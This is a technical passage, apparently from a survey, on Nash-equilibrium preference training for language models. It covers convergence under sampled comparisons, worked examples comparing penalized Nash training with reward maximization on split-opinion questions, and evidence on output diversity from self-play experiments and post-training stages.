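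Cai, Luo and colleagues require the guarantee to hold at every step, because otherwise a player could run an ordinary algorithm and switch to its average at the end. That switch would be enough for a developer who deploys only one model, but the developer would have to represent the average of many networks as a single network. The reduction doesn't remove this difficulty, because the new algorithm's current policy is itself such an average.

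### Learning from sampled comparisons

Most of these guarantees assume exact win rates, while real training estimates them from samples. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that sampling alone can prevent convergence. Their theorem covers games in which each player has two actions and the only equilibrium is fully mixed. Both players must also learn in a way that meets three conditions:

- Their regret, the shortfall from the best fixed action in hindsight, grows no faster than √t over t rounds, whatever the opponent does.
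- They respond only to how often the opponent has used each action.
- In any given round, their probability of an action moves in only one direction as that frequency rises.

Under these conditions, the players' mixed strategies cannot reliably converge to the equilibrium. The result also applies to optimistic variants, which do converge when players can see each other's exact probabilities.

Matching pennies shows why. Suppose the opponent has settled on tossing a fair coin. After a million rounds, the coin could easily have shown 500,500 heads. A player who wants to match the coins and uses multiplicative weights with a step size of 1/√t would then play heads about 88% of the time. Any learner with the best possible regret has to be this sensitive, because an excess of that size could also mean the opponent has changed strategy.

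The theorem doesn't apply directly to preference games, where a mixed strategy becomes necessary only with three or more responses. A fixed KL penalty also violates the regret condition, because staying near the reference loses the learner some wins. The result gives reason to expect trouble from noisy comparisons, but it doesn't rule out convergence in Nash training.

Sampling can also leave a response out of the mixture altogether. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li et al., 2026) studies INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization), which repeatedly trains a model on comparisons between its own current responses, with a KL penalty. The paper constructs a case in which INPO stays far from the equilibrium until the number of samples is on the order of exp(1/(4β)), which is about 12 at β = 0.1 but about 37 trillion at β = 0.008. This happens because the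 model seldom produces the responses it would need to compare. An unusual answer that belongs in the equilibrium could therefore stay out of the trained mixture because it was rare in the reference model. The paper proposes drawing some responses from a separate policy that seeks out poorly covered comparisons.

### Tests on actual cycles

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues ran several algorithms on a known cycle of three responses, with majorities of 90%, 90% and 80%. The cycle's equilibrium gives the responses 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11 of the output. Each policy was a simple probability distribution over the three responses and started at 20%, 50% and 30%.

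| Algorithm | Where the last policy went |
|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights and repeated IPO | Cycled away from the equilibrium |
| SPPO, a self-play method that approximates the same update | Cycled in much the same way |
| Repeated DPO, which trains on comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model | Jumped between nearly pure policies |
| INPO | Settled at the penalized equilibrium |
| COMAL | Settled at the original equilibrium |

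This agrees well with the theory, but three probabilities are far easier to control than a network with billions of parameters.

Chen, He and colleagues tested repeated IPO on 118 cyclic preference tables, again without training a language model. They built the tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. On average, the oscillations were larger when the steps were larger and when the reference followed the current policy more closely, but their size varied a lot between tables. The cycles could come from comparing different pairs on different qualities, so they are weak evidence that raters' overall preferences form cycles.

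The colour experiment is the most direct test of an actual language model on a known cycle, and self-play produced each colour about a third of the time. The experiment's entropy bonus works like a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, so it could have stopped the spiral.

### Evidence from language models at scale

Experiments on ordinary prompts mostly measure win rates. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, for up to 42 rounds with another model as the judge. COMAL's best checkpoint won 56% of comparisons with the best checkpoint from repeated IPO, and 55% and 51% with those from two versions of INPO. Repeated IPO improved quickly at first, then fell behind as its responses grew rapidly longer, which the researchers attribute to instability.

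That decline may not be cycling, because a model that learns to exploit a judge's preference for long answers could deteriorate in the same way. Nobody knows whether the judge's preferences on these prompts contained cycles. The training also departed from the theory, which uses randomly drawn pairs. For each prompt, the researchers sampled five responses and trained only on the best and the worst.

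Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to give safer answers. After three rounds, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers 79.5% of the time and the starting model's 9.6% of the time. Keeping the reference model fixed gave worse results, which they take as support for their theory. But a fixed reference also limits how far the model can move from its starting point, so it could hold back improvement even without a cycle. They chose safety because it is a single, well-defined quality, and cycles are least likely when raters judge only one quality.

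Training neural networks also adds errors that the theorems leave out. Many methods define each new policy as the solution to an optimization problem, but developers take only a few gradient steps towards it. Zhou and colleagues warn that these errors accumulate, and designed their method to need only one gradient step per update.

Win rates wouldn't show whether a model had learned the mixture, because a model that always gives one response from the mixture still wins half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. To test this, researchers would need to take a prompt with a known, uneven cycle, sample the final checkpoint many times, and compare its response frequencies with those of the equilibrium. They would also need to repeat the test at several checkpoints, because a policy that is still cycling can briefly come close to the right frequencies for some of the responses.

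## A question that splits raters 51 to 49

Many questions have two acceptable answers. Suppose a user asks, "Should I visit Rome in spring or in autumn?" The model can answer only "spring" or "autumn", and 51% of raters prefer "spring". Two responses can't form a preference cycle, so without a KL penalty, the Nash equilibrium is to answer "spring" every time. Any variety in the output comes from the penalty.

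### Without a penalty

"Spring" beats its only rival, so it is the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium policy gives it every time.

Like Nash training without a penalty, reward maximization always answers "spring" and ignores the 49% of raters who prefer "autumn". The Bradley-Terry score of "spring" is higher by only log(51/49), or about 0.04, but maximizing reward puts all the probability on the answer with the highest score. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same 51-49 split to show how RLHF can ignore a large minority.

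A small panel can also reverse a majority this narrow. Among 101 raters from this population, there is about a 42% chance that most prefer "autumn", in which case both methods would give "autumn" every time.

If raters split exactly 50-50, each answer wins half the time against any policy. Every policy is then an equilibrium, including one that always answers "spring" and one that always answers "autumn". The scores are also equal, so every policy maximizes the reward. The output therefore need not be evenly split, even though the raters are. With exact win rates, the self-play update multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the policy stays where it started. We expect it to drift if the updates use sampled comparisons instead.

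### The equilibrium with a penalty

In the penalized game of Munos and colleagues, a player's payoff is its win rate minus a coefficient τ times the KL divergence of its policy from the reference model. The payoff also includes τ times the opponent's divergence, but the player can't influence that part. Against a fixed opponent π′, the player therefore maximizes

Σ π(y) · P(y ≻ π′) − τ · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

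At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain. This means that P(y ≻ π′) − τ · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) has the same value for every response. Solving for π(y) gives the best reply to π′, and at the equilibrium the opponent uses the same policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*) / τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The policy appears on both sides, so in general we have to solve for it numerically.

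Only one policy satisfies this formula. If there were two equilibria, neither could lose to the other, and since their payoffs add up to 1, each would get exactly one half against the other. The second policy would then do as well against the first as the first does against itself, so both would be best replies to the first. But the derivation gives only one best reply to any opponent, so the two policies must be the same.

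With two answers, the formula becomes simple. If the policy gives "spring" with probability p, "spring" wins 0.51 − 0.01p of its comparisons with the policy and "autumn" wins 0.50 − 0.01p. The gap is 0.01 whatever p is, so

odds of "spring" = reference odds × exp(0.01 / τ).

If the reference model gives both answers equally often, "spring" gets 52.5% of the output at τ = 0.1 and 73.1% at τ = 0.01. If raters split evenly, the gap is zero and the policy equals the reference model at every positive τ. A tied game has infinitely many equilibria, and the penalty selects one based on the reference model, not on the raters' preferences.

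*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same exponential form for a general payoff and presents it as a guarantee against mode collapse, because every response the reference model can produce keeps a positive probability. The guarantee is weak because that probability can be tiny, such as about 1 in 22,000 for "autumn" at τ = 0.001.

### Equal penalties don't make a fair comparison

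With a penalty coefficient β, reward maximization multiplies the reference model's odds of "spring" by exp(0.04/β). The table gives the resulting share of "spring" outputs when the reference model starts at even odds.

| Penalty coefficient (τ or β) | Nash training | Reward maximization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| 0.25 | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 59.9% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 98.2% |

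In every row, Nash training gives the minority's answer more of the output. It would be easy to take this as evidence that the method protects minorities, but the difference comes from the units of the payoffs. If the majority exceeds one half by a margin m, the gap in win rates is m, while the gap in scores is

log((½ + m) / (½ − m)) ≈ 4m.

Here the gap is 0.01 for Nash training and 0.04 for reward maximization. Near an even split, Nash training with τ equal to a quarter of β gives the same policy as reward maximization. For example, Nash training with τ = 0.25 and reward maximization with β = 1 both give "spring" 51% of the time.

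When training includes a penalty, multiplying every payoff by four has the same effect as dividing the penalty by four. Even within Nash training, a developer who used voting theory's majority margins as payoffs, instead of win rates, would need twice the penalty to get the same policy.

Munos and colleagues used a penalty of 0.008 for Nash training, less than a quarter of the 0.05 they used for the RLHF baseline. With those penalties, Nash training would be less diverse on the Rome question, answering "spring" 78% of the time against 69% for RLHF. If raters split 60-40, "autumn" would appear about once in 270,000 responses under Nash training and once in 3,300 under RLHF. Munos and colleagues caution that the two methods are hard to compare fairly because they rely on different learned models. The units of the penalty also make the comparison difficult.

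Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model is fairer. With two answers, both methods multiply the reference odds of the majority's answer by some factor above 1. If the two policies have the same KL divergence, the factors must be equal, so the policies are identical. Nash training therefore has no diversity advantage on a two-answer question under this comparison.

### A 99-1 split

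Now suppose the user asks, "Should I take sunscreen to Rome in July?", and 99% of raters prefer "yes" to "no". The gap in win rates is 0.49 and the gap in scores is log(99), or about 4.6. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, "yes" gets the following shares.

| Penalty coefficient (τ or β) | Nash training | Reward maximization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.25 | 87.7% | Over 99.99% |
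| 0.1 | 99.3% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

The one-quarter rule no longer works. To give the same policy as reward maximization, τ would have to be about a ninth of β, because the gap in win rates can't exceed one half, even if raters are unanimous, while the gap in scores has no upper limit.

Developers normally use one coefficient for all prompts. If they chose τ = 0.25 to match reward maximization at β = 1 on the Rome question, Nash training would answer "no" to the sunscreen question 12% of the time, compared with 1% for reward maximization. A response that every rater rejects would also get 12%, which would make the output more varied without benefiting any minority.

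Both methods make "no" extremely rare at the much smaller penalties that Munos and colleagues used, so the choice between them matters for lopsided questions only when the penalty is strong.

### What else sets the target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, rather than a failure of training. The reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty define a target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this target tends to be concentrated in two common situations, when the penalty is weak and when several good responses get equal rewards.

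Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics, where every correct answer may score 1 and every wrong answer 0. If two solutions are both correct, the exponential factors cancel and their odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the penalty, just as they do when raters split 50-50. A solution that was 99 times as common as the other before training remains 99 times as common.

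If the reference model says "autumn" 90% of the time, Nash training at τ = 0.1 produces a model that says "spring", the majority's choice, only 11% of the time. With reward maximization at β = 0.1, the figure is 14%. GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards so that the target distribution gives substantial probability to all the high-reward responses. For example, if the two answers had equal rewards, adding β · log(9) to the reward for "spring" would cancel the reference model's 9-to-1 bias.

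The amount of training also matters. Each step of unpenalized self-play with step size η adds 0.01η to the log-odds of "spring". Starting from even odds with η = 1, "spring" takes about 460 steps to reach 99%. Reward maximization takes about 115 steps because its gap is four times as large. Stopping self-play after 100 steps gives 73.1%, the same result as a penalty of 0.01. A model can therefore look diverse because its developers stopped training early.

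*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes changing the objective by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare outcomes count for more. This makes the probabilities proportional to the rewards, so rewards of 51 and 49 would produce a 51-49 policy without a penalty.

Finally, the same coefficient can have different effects in different training code. Developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined two common estimators, each used either in the reward or as a separate term in the training loss. When the training samples come from the current policy, only one of the four combinations gives the correct gradient on average.

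Another combination puts the plain log-ratio in the loss. Its average gradient is zero, so it acts like no penalty, and we would expect the Rome policy to collapse whatever the coefficient. A third combination is standard in GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. If each answer is a single token, this combination's gradient is that of a KL divergence averaged over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. With it, reward maximization at β = 0.01 would give "spring" 89% of the time instead of 98%.

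### Matching the raters' split

Xiao and colleagues wanted the 51-49 question to produce a 51-49 policy. They define a preference-matching policy as one with

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

where r is the Bradley-Terry score. With two answers, these probabilities equal the raters' shares. To reach this policy, they add a term R(π(y)) to each response's reward and work out which function R makes the matching policy optimal.

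At the optimum, r(y) + R(π) + π · R′(π) must be the same for every response. For the matching policy, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π · R(π), so integrating both sides and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π, where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The last two terms add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so we can drop them and use R(π) = −log π.

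The average of −log π is the policy's entropy. Entropy bonuses are common in reinforcement learning. Developers usually tune the coefficient, but here it must be exactly 1. The bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every response equal probability. It produces the right probabilities for both example questions, 51% "spring" and 99% "yes". No single value of τ does this in Nash training with win-rate payoffs, because the first question requires a τ of about 0.25 and the second about 0.11.

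The uniform reference is a serious problem for real text. A vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, the size used by the small model OPT-1.3B, allows about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Even if every sensible response scored 20 points higher than every nonsensical one, and so was about 500 million times as likely, nonsense would still have nearly all the probability.

Xiao and colleagues saw this problem when they trained OPT-1.3B with the entropy term. Perplexity, which is generally lower for natural text, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. For the larger Llama-2-7B, it was 7.15 with the entropy term and 5.48 with standard RLHF, but some of the model's output was still unnatural.

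Paraphrases also distort this target, as in the "cat" and "feline" example. Adding a second wording of "spring" with the same score raises the total for "spring" from 51% to 67.5%. An ordinary KL penalty avoids this if the reference model divides its probability for "spring" between the two wordings.

To keep the text natural, Xiao and colleagues apply the entropy term only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and use the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. Their theorem guarantees that the policy matches preferences among responses whose probability is above the threshold. But they test thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, and a long response almost never has a probability that high. In practice the threshold presumably applies to individual tokens, and matching preferences token by token is not the same as matching them over complete responses.

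They measured success by sampling two responses to each prompt and comparing the trained model's relative odds with those implied by the reward model. The KL divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 (about 29%) for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 (about 41%) for OPT-1.3B, but these results come from different reward scales. Across the three scales tested, the improvement with the best threshold ranged from 13% to 30% for Llama-2-7B and from 19% to 41% for OPT-1.3B.

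The closer match did not make the output more varied. In the Llama-2-7B run with the 29% improvement, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the model on responses that were already likely under the reference model.

The measure compares the model with the reward model, so it can't show whether the reward model represents people accurately. It also compares individual strings, whose probabilities shrink rapidly with length. If each token has a probability of 0.8, adding 50 tokens makes a response about 70,000 times less likely. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model's relative odds for a pair of responses were usually extreme, and they suspect that differences in length are the cause. A model could give one string a much higher probability than another and still express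 both viewpoints often, using many different wordings.

### Changing the payoff of the game

Nash training might still match the raters' split with a different payoff. Shi and colleagues study games in which the payoff is Ψ(t), some function of the win probability t. They look for the policy that maximizes its worst-case payoff against an opponent who tries to minimize it. They first work out which functions Ψ preserve the useful properties of the ordinary game. The results in this table assume no ties, and the last two rows also assume that Ψ is continuous at one half.

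| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) is below Ψ(½) for t < ½, and at least Ψ(½) for t > ½ |
| Also mixes whenever there is no Condorcet winner | In addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) |
| Also stays within the Smith set | In addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) |

The win probability and its log-odds both meet all three conditions, but the square root of the win probability meets only the first. Suppose three responses form a cycle with 90% majorities, and each also beats a fourth response by 55 to 45. With square-root payoffs, a large win adds too little to make up for a large loss, so the fourth response, which loses only narrowly, has the highest worst-case payoff. The policy therefore gives the fourth response every time, although a majority prefers each of the others to it.

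Squaring the win probability, by contrast, guarantees mixing when there is no Condorcet winner, but the mixture can include responses from outside the Smith set. Suppose there are two cycles of three responses, both with 90% majorities, and each response in the upper cycle beats each response in the lower one by 55 to 45. The Smith set is the upper cycle, but 26% of the policy's output comes from the lower cycle.

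A learned preference model can break the last condition even if developers use its win probabilities directly. Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use don't guarantee that the probability of preferring y to y′ and the probability of preferring y′ to y add up to 1. Evaluating each pair in both orders and averaging the results would fix this.

### Why no simple payoff matches preferences

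A payoff that always selects the Condorcet winner can't match preferences, because it gives "spring" everything. Shi and colleagues ask whether a payoff without that property could do better. Their theorem covers any target policy π* that gives positive probability to all n responses, and makes two assumptions about the payoff:

- Whenever the two players give the same response, the payoff is a constant C.
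- When they give different responses i and j, the payoff is f(π*ᵢ/π*ⱼ), for one smooth function f that doesn't depend on n or on the target in any other way.

The second assumption reflects what we can learn from raters' comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the preference between two responses depends only on the ratio of their target probabilities. By the theorem, no such payoff makes π* the unique equilibrium policy for every possible target.

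The proof starts from a form of indifference. If π* is the unique equilibrium policy and includes every response, it must earn the same average payoff against each response j that the opponent could give. That average is

C · π*ⱼ + Σ π*ᵢ · f(π*ᵢ/π*ⱼ), summed over every i other than j.

Now choose two opposing responses, and shift a tiny amount of target probability between two others. The average payoffs against the two opposing responses must change by the same amount. When there are at least five responses, this can hold for every target only if the derivative of x · f(x) is constant, which means that f(x) = a/x + b for some constants a and b. With this f, the average payoff against j becomes

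b + (C + (n − 1)a − b) · π*ⱼ.

For this to be the same for every j, the expression in brackets must be zero, so b = C + (n − 1)a. If a is zero, every payoff equals C and every policy is an equilibrium, so π* isn't unique. If a is not zero, the payoff depends on n, which the assumptions rule out.

Matching becomes possible if the payoff can depend on n. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the payoff is n − 1 when the responses are the same and −π*ⱼ/π*ᵢ when they differ. The trained policy's payoffs for the Rome question are as follows.

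| Trained policy's answer | Opponent says "spring" | Opponent says "autumn" |
|---|---|---|
| "Spring" | 1 | −0.96 |
| "Autumn" | −1.04 | 1 |

This is a lopsided version of matching pennies in which the trained policy is the player who wins on a match. A policy that answers "spring" 51% of the time averages zero against either answer, and any other policy does worse against one of them. But to use this payoff, a developer would need to know the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. Shi and colleagues also give a payoff that doesn't depend on that number, but it uses the target probabilities, and computing them requires summing over all the responses.

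The theorem leaves open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could work. It also doesn't cover games with a penalty, which Shi and colleagues leave for future work. In one such game, matching is easy. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and the payoff is the log-odds of winning, which equals r(y) − r(y′). The opponent's score then has no effect on which response is best, and the penalized equilibrium is

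π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / τ).

With τ = 1 and a uniform reference, this is the preference-matching policy, which answers "spring" 51% of the time. But penalized reward maximization gives the same formula, so the match comes from the penalty, not from the opponent.

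## Measured diversity of models trained by self-play

If much of a Nash-trained model's variety comes from the penalty, changing the penalty should change the variety even when the game stays the same. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real language models by adding different penalties to the training loss of SPPO, a self-play method that has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

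### The RSPO experiments

The diversity test used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. Training ran for three rounds, each with about 20,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and PairRM, a small preference model, compared them in pairs to produce the win rates used in self-play.

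Tang and colleagues tried three kinds of penalty:

- Reverse KL is the usual KL penalty, which averages over the policy's own responses.
- Forward KL averages the logarithm of π_ref(y)/π(y) over the reference model's responses.
- The chi-squared penalty averages the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) itself over the policy's responses. It therefore charges more than reverse KL for a response that has become far more common than it was in the reference model.

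The diversity scores are Self-BLEU scores, calculated from 16 responses to each prompt in the AlpacaEval benchmark. Self-BLEU measures shared wording, so lower scores mean more variety. For quality, a GPT-4 judge compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates below include AlpacaEval's correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Penalty | Self-BLEU after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate after rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
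|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 0.751, 0.754, 0.758 | 24.8%, 26.9%, 28.5% |
| Chi-squared | 0.745, 0.740, 0.739 | 26.7%, 28.8%, 30.0% |
| Forward and reverse KL together | 0.747, 0.743, 0.714 | 23.2%, 27.9%, 35.4% |
| Reverse KL | 0.747, 0.730, 0.691 | 25.5%, 32.3%, 34.2% |

All four models were trained on the same game with the same preference model, so the differences between them come from the penalty. The model without a penalty was trained toward the plain Nash equilibrium, the policy that its advocates say is diverse. Its output was the least varied of the four and became slightly less varied with each round.

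Variety and quality rose together here, which makes the third-round Self-BLEU scores hard to compare. The gap in Self-BLEU is smaller between models with similar win rates. SPPO reached a 28.5% win rate after three rounds, with a Self-BLEU of 0.758. The chi-squared model reached 28.8% after two rounds with a Self-BLEU of 0.740, and the model with both KL penalties reached 27.9% with 0.743. The lowest Self-BLEU scores, 0.714 and 0.691, belong to models with win rates above 34%. SPPO never reached 34%, even when Tang and colleagues ran their own copy of it for nine rounds. Its win rate in that run peaked at 29.2% in the third round and fell to 24.5% by the ninth, while the average length of its answers nearly doubled.

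The experiment compares self-play only with other versions of self-play. It gives no Self-BLEU score for Mistral before training, so the results don't show whether self-play made the model's output more or less varied. There is also no score for a model trained with PPO or DPO, so the results can't show whether self-play preserves more variety than reward maximization.

### What Self-BLEU measures

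BLEU scores a machine translation by how many of its short word sequences, usually one to four words long, also appear in human translations of the same text. Self-BLEU applies this to a set of responses from one model. It treats each response in turn as the machine translation and the others as the human translations, then averages the scores. If all the responses are identical, the score is 1.

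The dinner prompt shows the weakness of this measure. Take three possible answers:

- "Make a lentil curry tonight"
- "Make a mushroom risotto tonight"
- "Try curry with some lentils"

For simplicity, suppose we count only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The first two answers share three words out of five and one pair out of four, so their score is the geometric mean of these fractions, about 0.39. The first and third answers share one word and no pairs, so their score is 0. By Self-BLEU, two suggestions of lentil curry are therefore more varied than a curry and a risotto.

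The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) notes that most common diversity measures compare surface wording, and recommends using them alongside other criteria because more varied text can be less clear. It also notes that researchers use the name Self-BLEU both for a diversity measure and for a measure that compares a model's output with its input.

Scores from different studies are not comparable either, because taking more samples raises the score. A response is more likely to share a phrase with one of 15 others than with one of three. Tang and colleagues also kept only the first 200 tokens of each response. This stops differences in length from distorting the comparison, but the answers averaged around 2,000 characters, so the scores probably cover less than half of a typical answer.

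The drop from 0.758 to 0.691 is good evidence that the wording became more varied, but weaker evidence that the model gave a wider range of answers.

### Why reverse KL helped most

Researchers usually associate reverse KL with narrow output. It penalizes the policy for producing responses that are rare in the reference model, but does not directly penalize it for dropping common ones. Forward KL does penalize such omissions, so one might expect it to preserve more variety.

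Tang and colleagues attribute the opposite result to variety in the reference model's responses. If its likely responses fall into several distinct groups, as they may after training on varied text, a penalty for moving away from the reference can restore groups that self-play would otherwise remove. This agrees with the formula for the penalized equilibrium, in which groups that win equally often keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. Reverse KL produces narrow output mainly when the policy is too simple to represent several groups at once, and a language model can represent many.

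They attribute the smaller gain from the combined penalty to how they estimated forward KL. They weighted each of the policy's own responses by π_ref(y)/π(y) and clipped large weights to keep training stable. Clipping weakens the penalty for responses the policy has almost stopped producing, the ones forward KL is supposed to preserve.

In a small synthetic test, the possible responses were points on a plane, and many were equally good. Self-play without a penalty tended to converge on a single point, while a penalized version kept producing points from across the good region. The paper's text describes the penalty as maximum entropy, which is equivalent to reverse KL towards a uniform reference, but the figure's caption calls it forward KL. The test therefore supports using a penalty but doesn't show which kind is better.

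Sampled comparisons can make a policy drift among tied responses, as on the Rome question with a 50-50 split, and without a penalty nothing pulls it back. Real preference models make the drift worse because they seldom rate two responses as equal. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that PairRM often strongly prefers one of two responses even when they mean almost the same thing. SPPO then amplifies this preference. With the paper's settings, a response that wins 51% of its comparisons has a target probability 22,000 times its current one, although training stops far short of the target.

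Their remedy moves each win rate towards 50% in proportion to the similarity of the two responses. If the similarity is 0.95 and PairRM gives one response a 90% win rate, training uses 52% instead. This should slow the collapse onto one wording, but it doesn't help the model keep giving different answers. A second part of the method pushes apart the model's internal representations of the better and worse responses. Chen, Zhu and colleagues say this keeps the model from degenerating into a narrow set of outputs. But a model can represent two responses very differently and still almost never produce one of them.

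### What papers on Nash training measured

Chen, Zhu and colleagues did not test that claim by measuring the variety of the model's output. They reported win rates and benchmark scores, as most papers on Nash training do.

| Method | Evidence on quality | Evidence on diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Win rates among 14 summarization models | None from trained models, only a calculated example |
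| SPO (the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues) | Choice of the majority's favourite in the colour experiment | How often each colour appeared in the same experiment |
| SPPO | Win rates and benchmark scores | Self-BLEU, measured later by Tang and colleagues |
| INPO | Win rates and benchmark scores | None in the main experiments |
| Multiplayer Nash preference optimization | Win rates and benchmark scores | None |
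| S-SPPO | Win rates and benchmark scores | None |
| RSPO | Win rates and benchmark scores | Self-BLEU |

The best Nash-MD model of Munos and colleagues beat their RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons, which doesn't show whether its summaries varied.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO, 2024) tested two sources of preferences. One was a Bradley-Terry reward model, which can't represent a preference cycle, and the other was a preference model that compared two responses directly. On AlpacaEval, INPO won 37.6% of comparisons when trained with the reward model and 42.6% when trained with the preference model. The preference model may have helped because it could represent cycles, or because it judged individual pairs more accurately. Only the first explanation would lead us to expect more varied output.

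Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extended the game from two players to several and claimed "improved coverage of diverse preference structures". In their main version, the current model trains against a weighted combination of its earlier versions. The resulting model won 57.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, while INPO won 56.1% and DPO won 54.4%. But all the preferences in this version came from a single reward model that gives each response one score. Such preferences can't form a cycle, so the unpenalized equilibrium is to give the highest-scoring response every time, unless responses tie for first place.

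Wu and colleagues' other version gives each player its own reward model, which is closer to having several groups of raters. The game is no longer constant-sum, so the usual guarantees don't apply, and training produces a separate model for each player. They evaluated these models one at a time by win rate, but did not check whether the models gave different answers from one another or whether any one of them gave a wider range of answers.

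The colour experiment is still the most direct comparison of Nash training with reward maximization on diversity, although it used just three one-word answers and no KL penalty.

The result of a larger comparison would depend on the baseline. *AdvisorQA* (2024) used Self-BLEU to compare models trained to give advice, and found that PPO produced more varied answers than DPO or supervised fine-tuning. A Nash-trained model's answers could therefore be more varied than a DPO model's but less varied than a PPO model's.

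### How much diversity remains before preference training

Most of these methods start from a model that has learned to imitate example responses through supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety each stage of training removes. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published the checkpoint from every stage.

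Their main measure uses a second model to convert each response into a vector, so that responses with similar meanings get similar vectors. Diversity is the average distance between the vectors of responses to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
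|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nash training would replace the DPO stage. If it caused no loss of diversity and the other stages had the same effects as before, the share of the original diversity that the Think model keeps would rise only slightly, from 38% to 42%, while the Instruct model's share would rise substantially, from 34% to 57%.

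Nash training could in principle increase a model's diversity by raising the probability of neglected responses that win their comparisons. But it learns only from responses that the model still produces. A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem, because the reference model is normally the fine-tuned model, which has already lost much of its variety. In the RSPO experiments, too, the penalty pulled towards a model already trained to follow instructions.

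Karouzos and colleagues link the size of the diversity loss to the training data. The Think model, which learned from the reasoning and answers of just two other models, lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts on contested topics. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and then trained on responses from a wider range of sources, which typically restored about 40% of the lost diversity. The two models also had different starting points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

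*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives further reason to focus on the data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han measured the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt match, and divided the model's figure by the figure for the people it should represent. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as the people do. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on people's answers, all four came close to 1.

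On programming problems, some of the models began with more varied solutions than human programmers, and fine-tuning lowered that variety towards the human level instead of raising it. Supervised fine-tuning therefore moves the variety of a model's output towards that of its training data, which doesn't always mean narrowing it. For the Think model, that data came from two teachers.

Diversity can fall because a model gives fewer wrong answers, which doesn't harm users. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers. On a set of instruction-following tasks, 83% of the drop in diversity remained when they counted only correct responses, but on one set of programming tasks only 38% did. In creative writing, 16 stories from the original model were equivalent to about seven distinct stories, while 16 from the Think or Instruct model were equivalent to fewer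 than three. Yet an automated judge preferred the later models' stories more than 97% of the time.

They also found that variety in wording and variety in meaning can move in opposite directions. On the creative writing task, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The wording score counts distinct word sequences, so it is closely related to Self-BLEU. The gains in the RSPO experiments could therefore have come with a similar loss of variety in meaning, which Self-BLEU alone would not detect.

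### When raters prefer the familiar answer

Another cause of collapse is typicality bias in the comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues reported in a 2025 study of verbalized sampling, the technique of prompting a model to list several possible responses with their probabilities. As Skobelev and colleagues summarize the finding, raters tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

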